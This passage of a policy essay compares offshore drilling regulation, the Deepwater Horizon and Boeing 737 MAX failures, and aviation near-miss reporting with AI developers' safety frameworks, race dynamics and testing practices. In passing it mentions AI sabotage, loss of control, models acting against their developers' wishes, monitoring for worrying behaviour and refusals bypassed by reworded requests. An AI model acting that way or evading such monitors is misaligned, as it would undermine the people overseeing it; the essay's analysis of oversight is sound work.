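BP's published investigation said there was no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the pressure, although its investigators' notes described the call to Hafle. The court inferred that the investigators had left out the call to avoid more blame for BP. Halliburton later pleaded guilty to destroying computer simulations of the cement job. Wagner's argument about chemical companies concerns evidence they choose not to collect, but the threat of liability can also lead companies to hide evidence they already have.

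### What the companies paid

The court found BP reckless and the two contractors negligent. The payments in the table are approximate and include settlements and penalties outside this ruling.

| Company | Share of fault | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 67% | $65 billion by 2018 |
| Transocean | 30% | $1.6 billion |
| Halliburton | 3% | $1.1 billion |

BP bore two-thirds of the fault but paid about 96% of this total. One reason is that it had promised in its contracts to cover much of the contractors' liability for a spill, and the court enforced those promises. Such contracts give the company in charge a strong incentive to prevent a spill, but weaken the contractors' incentive to volunteer bad news. The contractors still had to pay penalties.

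Federal law capped BP's liability for damages from a spill at $75 million, although clean-up costs had no limit. The cap does not apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, and BP waived it anyway. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014, 2023) raised the cap to $133.65 million from January 2015 and later to about $167.8 million, roughly 0.25% of what the disaster cost BP.

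The cap probably does not explain why BP skipped the cement log, because it did not cover the response and clean-up, on which BP spent about $14 billion. If BP had expected a blowout to cost only $75 million, the $1 million log would have been worth running if it reduced the chance of one by more than 1.3 percentage points. At $14 billion, a reduction of one in 14,000 would have been enough, and at the final bill of $65 billion, one in 65,000. Nobody could have predicted that bill, but BP's engineers already had several reasons to doubt the cement, so BP seems to have taken less care than its own financial interest required.

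The National Commission blamed management. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, at least seven of which saved time, and found no sign that anyone had formally compared the dangers of the alternatives. It could not say whether anybody had knowingly accepted more risk to save money, but the court called three of BP's decisions profit-driven. Whatever the motive, the staff could see what each day's delay cost, while the cost of a blowout was remote and uncertain. A smaller company might have made the same choices simply because it would have gone bankrupt long before paying $65 billion.

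The ruling also showed a weakness in punitive damages. The judge thought BP's conduct deserved them, but under binding precedent, a company generally owes them only if the recklessness came from its policies or from officials who set policy. Vidrine and Hafle did not set policy. Such a rule gives senior managers a reason to leave dangerous decisions to subordinates. The Clean Water Act has no such exception, and JURIST's *Federal judge finds BP bears majority of responsibility for Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2014) reported that the ruling could cost BP up to $18 billion. The following year, BP agreed to a $5.5 billion penalty under that law, as part of a settlement worth about $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states.

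### A regulator with conflicting roles

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their safety. Four days before the blowout, BP asked MMS for permission to place a second cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, instead of within the usual 1,000 feet. This meant removing more of the heavy fluid that held back the oil and gas. The rules allowed an exception only if it was at least as safe as the normal method. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, and the National Commission could not tell what the official had done to check it. The agency did not require a negative pressure test.

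The government split MMS into three bodies in 2010 and 2011, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. This was a smaller change than Britain's, because all three stayed within the Department of the Interior. Separation solves only part of the problem. The commission found that MMS lacked the staff and training to question the industry's engineers, and that companies, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight. An independent regulator with the same resources might have approved BP's request just as quickly.

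New American rules required negative pressure tests and written safety management systems, which outside auditors check. The commission had recommended an approach similar to Britain's, but companies can still begin work without the regulator accepting a safety case.

### Does the safety case regime work better?

The commission's full report, *Deep Water* (2011), found that from 2004 to 2009 the offshore industry's death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both. This is some evidence for European regulation in general, but weaker evidence for safety cases, because Norway, the other large European producer, did not use Britain's system of accepted safety cases. Most offshore deaths come from smaller accidents, such as falls, which may have little to do with the risk of a blowout.

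No installation in British waters has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regulations took effect in 1993. But Piper Alpha was the only such accident in the 21 years after production began in 1967. At that rate, there would still be about a 20% chance of having none in 33 years.

The record on more frequent problems is mixed. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety equipment, although every installation needed an accepted safety case. It counted 85 major or significant leaks of oil and gas in 2009–10, up from 61 the year before.

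Transocean also had a near miss in British waters four months before Macondo. A crew had passed a negative pressure test and was replacing drilling fluid with seawater when gas entered the pipe and fluid spilled onto the rig floor. The crew closed the well in time, but Transocean lost more than 11 days and £5 million. The company warned some of its North Sea rigs, but by its own account the warning never reached the Deepwater Horizon. OE Digital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* adds that the British authorities had a report on the incident but kept it confidential. A safety regulator can therefore have useful information without getting it to the people who need it.

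A British-style safety case might not have prevented the Macondo blowout. Transocean, the rig's owner, would have written it, while BP made the most dangerous decisions about the well. Britain covers wells separately by requiring the well's operator to notify HSE of its plans and have an independent examiner review the design. Those requirements might have helped, but only if someone had reviewed each change BP made to its procedure for closing the well. BP changed the procedure repeatedly in the final week, and the crew first saw the last version on the day of the blowout.

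Australia already required safety cases for offshore facilities when the Montara well blew out in the Timor Sea in August 2009 and leaked for more than ten weeks. The safety case did not cover the well, which was the responsibility of a different regulator. The official inquiry found that this regulator had approved the company's plans with too little scrutiny.

### When a safety case argues for a fixed conclusion

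The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have uncovered the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not disclose these figures when it presented the work as complete.

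Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The supervisors at Macondo made a similar mistake when they kept looking for innocent explanations of the pressure. Leveson would have engineers start by looking for ways the system could become dangerous. She also points out that there is little good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Her concern about bias applies to any company that writes the safety argument for its own product, including an AI developer with a safety framework.

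Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by people who knew the aircraft well. He suggested calling them "risk cases". The Nimrod's safety case also lacked an outside check that Britain requires offshore. The Ministry of Defence owned and flew the aircraft, paid for the safety case and decided whether it was good enough, and no outside regulator could have grounded the fleet.

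## Aircraft: manufacturers that certify their own designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before it can carry passengers, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. This delegation has coincided with decades of improving safety. The FAA also relied on it when approving the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

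### How the FAA approves an airliner

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show through analysis and tests that the design meets the FAA's safety standards, and the FAA has to confirm that it does.

A company that modifies an older model can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA may excuse the new version from some newer standards. Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a 1967 design. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without a modern system that helps pilots prioritise warnings, because the FAA accepted that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive.

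The fullest account of how delegation worked on the MAX is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had about 1,500 "authorised representatives", employees who judged its designs for the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them. Under an older arrangement, such people had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. From 2009, most of them had to go through Boeing's managers to reach the agency's engineers. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for a representative with concerns to reach anyone there.

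### The case for delegation

A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, so replacing the representatives would have meant hiring more than 30 people for each existing employee. Delegating routine work also speeds up approval and lets the agency's own experts concentrate on unfamiliar designs. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate for the same reasons.

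The FAA has used delegation for more than 50 years. Deaths per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before the crashes. From 2010 to 2018, the country's airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger was killed in that period. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

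This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but better engines, navigation and pilot training also contributed. Most airliners in service in those years predated the 2009 arrangement. In a survey of FAA safety employees that ended in 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated inappropriately, though only a quarter of the staff took part.

### A new aircraft without new training

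In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. The following spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes, and within months Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

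Boeing told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million on this contract alone. Managers therefore had a financial reason to resist any feature that might lead to more training. In 2013 they rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of this risk.

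The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and mounted differently, which affected the plane's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a false reading from that sensor could cause the software to force the plane towards the ground.

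The committee documented four occasions on which authorised representatives knew something important and apparently did not tell the FAA.

| Year | What people at Boeing knew | What the representatives did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four learned of it, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
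| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid more certification work and training | One agreed to the plan |
| 2016 | MCAS might activate repeatedly or respond to a faulty sensor | One raised the problem with colleagues, who discounted it |
| 2017 | An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes | One agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 |

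The rules did not require Boeing to share the simulator result, even though FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The representatives had the expertise that supporters of delegation value, and one of them identified the main danger more than two years before the first crash. But Boeing, their employer, was in a hurry, and its managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

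The FAA was meanwhile delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. In March 2016, Boeing's two managers in charge of the MAX approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

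Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later said that when he approved the redesign he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the simulator test had gone so badly. He signed off on the key design decisions but relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. The problem of many hands can therefore arise inside a single company, when the people who understand a danger are not the ones who approve the design.

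In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted that pilots could switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training. It estimated that the computer course they would take instead would last about two hours.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance entry did not mention cutting the power. The next day another crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

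Indonesia's official 2019 accident report listed nine contributing factors. They included MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the incomplete maintenance record.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify grounding them. Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe to get it certified, but once the plane was in service, the FAA wanted evidence that it was dangerous before grounding it, even after a crash.

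On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 blamed MCAS. American accident investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's response. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and lifted the order 20 months later.

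Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. At that cost, giving Southwest the full $391 million in discounts would have paid off if simulator training had cut the chance of such a loss by slightly more than two percentage points. Like BP's staff at Macondo, Boeing's managers knew what the precaution would cost but had no comparable estimate of the danger.

Earlier penalties had given Boeing little reason to change. In 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA investigations, and up to $24 million more if it broke the settlement's terms. Its gross profits over the previous five years had exceeded $80 billion. After the crashes, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, but only about $244 million was a criminal fine. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury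 acquitted him.

### Delegation after the MAX

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command and could cause a disaster if they failed. Before the agency delegates work on a critical system, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves the representatives a company selects and gives them FAA advisers. Managers may not interfere with the representatives' work.

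These rules address the failures to share information about MCAS, but the manufacturer still pays the representatives. In September 2025 the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other alleged violations.

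Some of those violations came to light after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and had closed it without four bolts. They made no record of opening it, so nobody later in the process knew to check. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA's oversight.

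The FAA responded to the accident by limiting production of the MAX to 38 planes a month. The limit has since risen to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). If each plane sells for $50 million, those nine extra planes bring in $450 million a month, so the limit gave Boeing a much stronger incentive than the proposed fine did.

The FAA has also returned some of the authority it took from Boeing. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority for all new planes of both types from 20 July. The FAA had seen similar results in Boeing's weeks and its own, and wanted its inspectors to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The comparison is useful evidence,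 but Boeing knew the FAA was watching and might check less strictly now that the trial is over.

This authority covers finished aircraft. As Airways notes, it does not mean Boeing is certifying the two designs again. However, the FAA never fully ended delegated design work, and in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years.

Congress also used the approval of a later model to improve planes already in service. It exempted the MAX 10 from a deadline for modern crew alerts, but required safety upgrades across the MAX fleet once the FAA had certified the MAX 10. The FAA did so in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

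### Confidential reports of near misses

The Lion Air crew that landed safely had information that might have saved the next crew. Aviation's system for collecting such information grew out of an earlier crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

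The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots or airlines, to run the programme. NASA has operated the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the FAA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA, whose analysts read them and may phone the sender for details. The analysts then remove identifying information, send back a dated receipt and add many of the reports to a public database. The FAA is not allowed to use the reports to punish anyone, except those involving accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities.

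The sender also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence provided that:

- the violation was accidental, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

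This reverses the incentive that Wagner described among chemical companies, for which evidence of danger was a legal liability. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude does not know whether the FAA will find out, so reporting the mistake is safer than staying silent. The conditions prevent people from using reports to excuse deliberate or repeated violations.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The resulting changes include corrected charts and clearer airport markings. These changes are good evidence that the reports lead to fixes, but they do not establish how many accidents the reports prevent. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also does not measure how common a problem is.

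NASA cannot make anyone act on a warning sent to its reporting system. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an American captain complained through it that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the plane kept flying until the second crash. The system is also designed mainly for people who operate and maintain aircraft. Before the first crash, pilots could hardly have reported a danger in software that Boeing had left out of their manual, and the engineers who knew about it were not among the system's usual users.

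### Lessons for AI evaluators

Kierans and colleagues point out that developers, or evaluators under contract, do most of the safety checks on the most capable AI models. These evaluators are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who had legal authority from the FAA and worked inside the company. An AI evaluator usually sees only what the developer chooses to show, and may lose access to the next model after publishing a damaging result. No federal agency in the United States has a general power to keep unsafe AI models off the market, as the FAA has for aircraft.

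The MAX case suggests that, besides access, an evaluator would need to see unfavourable internal results, such as Boeing's simulator test, and be free to take concerns directly to a regulator. Developers would also have to report major changes made after an evaluation, because approval of an early version may mean little if the company later gives the model new tools or permissions, as Boeing gave MCAS more power.

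Kierans and colleagues recommend borrowing from the rules for aviation software, which require companies to document their work throughout development so that regulators can audit it. They argue that such rules have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Documentation would make AI developers easier to check, but someone also has to question the assumptions behind the work. MCAS largely did what Boeing had designed it to do, and the fatal mistake was assuming that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction in time.

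Confidential reporting could help AI developers learn from one another's near misses, alongside the mandatory incident reports that some states now require. Unlike pilots, AI researchers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so immunity would have to protect them from their employers. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a detailed description of an incident might identify the company and even the person who reported it.

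## AI companies' own safety frameworks

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, the developer of an advanced AI model in the United States usually decides for itself whether to release it. It decides under a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some states now require large developers to publish a framework, but each company writes its own and can revise it.

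### How a framework works

The research organisation METR proposed safety frameworks for AI companies in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had published one. In its framework, each company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and it tests its models to see how close they are to that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, and its leaders then decide whether to release the model.

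Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. To check whether a model meets it, testers can ask the model expert questions, or compare how well beginners do with and without its help. They have to test its abilities thoroughly, because a model that refuses a plain request may answer a cleverly worded one. For models above this threshold, Anthropic promises to keep filters that block dangerous requests, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and protect the models' weights from theft.

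The table compares this policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and loss of control |
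| What a threshold triggers | Stronger safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level | A safety case, before wide release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

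An internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Britain has a similar rule for oil platforms, but there the regulator accepts the case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the company's tighter security standard but calls the framework's governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

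Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for outside review. But it is required to bring in a reviewer only if a model has passed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits so much that readers could not judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can also ask for a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, which avoids one weakness of Boeing's system. They see almost everything and can publish their criticisms, but they cannot block a release, and their comments will usually arrive after the chief executive has approved the report.

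### How the promises to pause changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

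Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The policy now separates the plans the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. One of these recommendations is that developers make a strong case that each potentially dangerous model is safe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not arisen yet.

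Anthropic's old policy already had exceptions, although the new one describes it as applying regardless of what other developers did. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

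Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that passes the threshold for automated research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

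Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its leaders would decide at the time. If every developer adopted the same policy, each could continue because the others were continuing.

Anthropic counts the threshold for automated research as met if AI takes over the work of all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

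OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. The 2025 version added that OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this clause to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

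In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep a model from going further, if the model came close to a critical level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. ConductAtlas reports that the current version describes security measures as fully beneficial only if the industry adopts them widely.

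This reasoning is most convincing for theft and misuse, since a criminal who cannot use one company's model may turn to an equally capable one. It is weaker for accidents inside a company. If two developers each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model, either can roughly halve the total risk by eliminating its own, even if the other does nothing.

### Other revisions, in both directions

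In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also dropped a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, on the grounds that such details go out of date. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its main security standard to a model, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

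In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the new framework explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and took more account of models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use. But the commentary concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

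More recent changes would require some safety checks earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its framework no longer suited the systems it was building. The following month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

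### A model of the race

Anthropic's fear that careless rivals would set the pace resembles a result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams.

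Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, where Δ is the size of its lead. If e = 1, meaning that losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level can be no higher than Δ.

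Adding teams shrinks the average gap between the best two. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1, calculated from the model's equilibrium.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, because teams that know they are almost level cut safety nearly to nothing, and the extra caution of a team that knows it is far ahead does not make up for this. The danger falls if teams care less about losing, or if skill affects the result more than skipping precautions does. A law requiring the same level of safety from every team would leave the order of finish unchanged, so no team would lose the race by being careful.

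The model has only one race and one winner, while real companies overtake one another repeatedly and can all make money, so its percentages are not forecasts. But the link between a developer's lead and its caution is realistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay used up half of its lead. His comment also suggests Anthropic will rarely have the clear lead that would trigger the first of its two promises to wait.

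### Can safety win customers and staff?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that safety can also attract people to a company, whereas the race model assumes that it only slows the company down. He calls the result a "Race to the Top". He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition can also push companies to cut safety, and that a developer at the front speeds up the whole field.

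Shavell's model of liability suggests that customers will pay for safety that protects them but have less reason to pay for safety that protects strangers. A business has good reason to prefer an AI model that does not delete its files or invent legal cases. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons mainly protects strangers, and it may annoy customers by blocking harmless questions too. Employees, however, may also care about protecting strangers, and a company that needs scarce researchers has to take their views seriously.

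Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence. But the spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for his view. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Exceptions that apply when rivals are careless then spread as well.

### What companies spend on safety

Outsiders cannot reliably tell how much AI companies spend on safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but does not give the fraction. Most figures that developers have published cover a single project or delay.

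In July 2023, OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year programme. Soon afterwards, in May 2024, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that much computing power.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system examines a model's activity as it works and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The system adds about 20% to the computing power required, so a company with a fixed number of chips could do about a sixth less training. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required the system for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The company also paused such training for about two weeks.

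Staff numbers are even harder to establish. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety at the organisations it covered, a rough count across the field. Even a team's existence can be disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

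The companies also have no common definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one developer might count the cost as safety and another as product development. A developer could honestly report a rising safety budget while using a smaller share of its computing power for safety each year.

The *AI Safety Index*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares AI companies' safety practices, not their spending. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. None of the eight companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that exceeds human abilities. The experts relied on public documents and a voluntary survey, so the grades partly reflect how much each company discloses. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development,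 and a group with other priorities might have chosen different criteria.

### Claims of shortened testing

Testing time is easier to compare than budgets, because launch dates are public. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true of standard questions a computer can mark, but one person who worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

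The most serious allegation, made in *Raine v. OpenAI*, is that the company squeezed months of planned GPT-4o evaluation into a week after bringing the launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event. OpenAI denies that its testing was inadequate, but the lawsuit is not the only source for the claim about the schedule. The *Washington Post* had reported in July 2024, before Raine's death, that employees felt pressure to finish the main tests for catastrophic risks in a week. OpenAI told the newspaper that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

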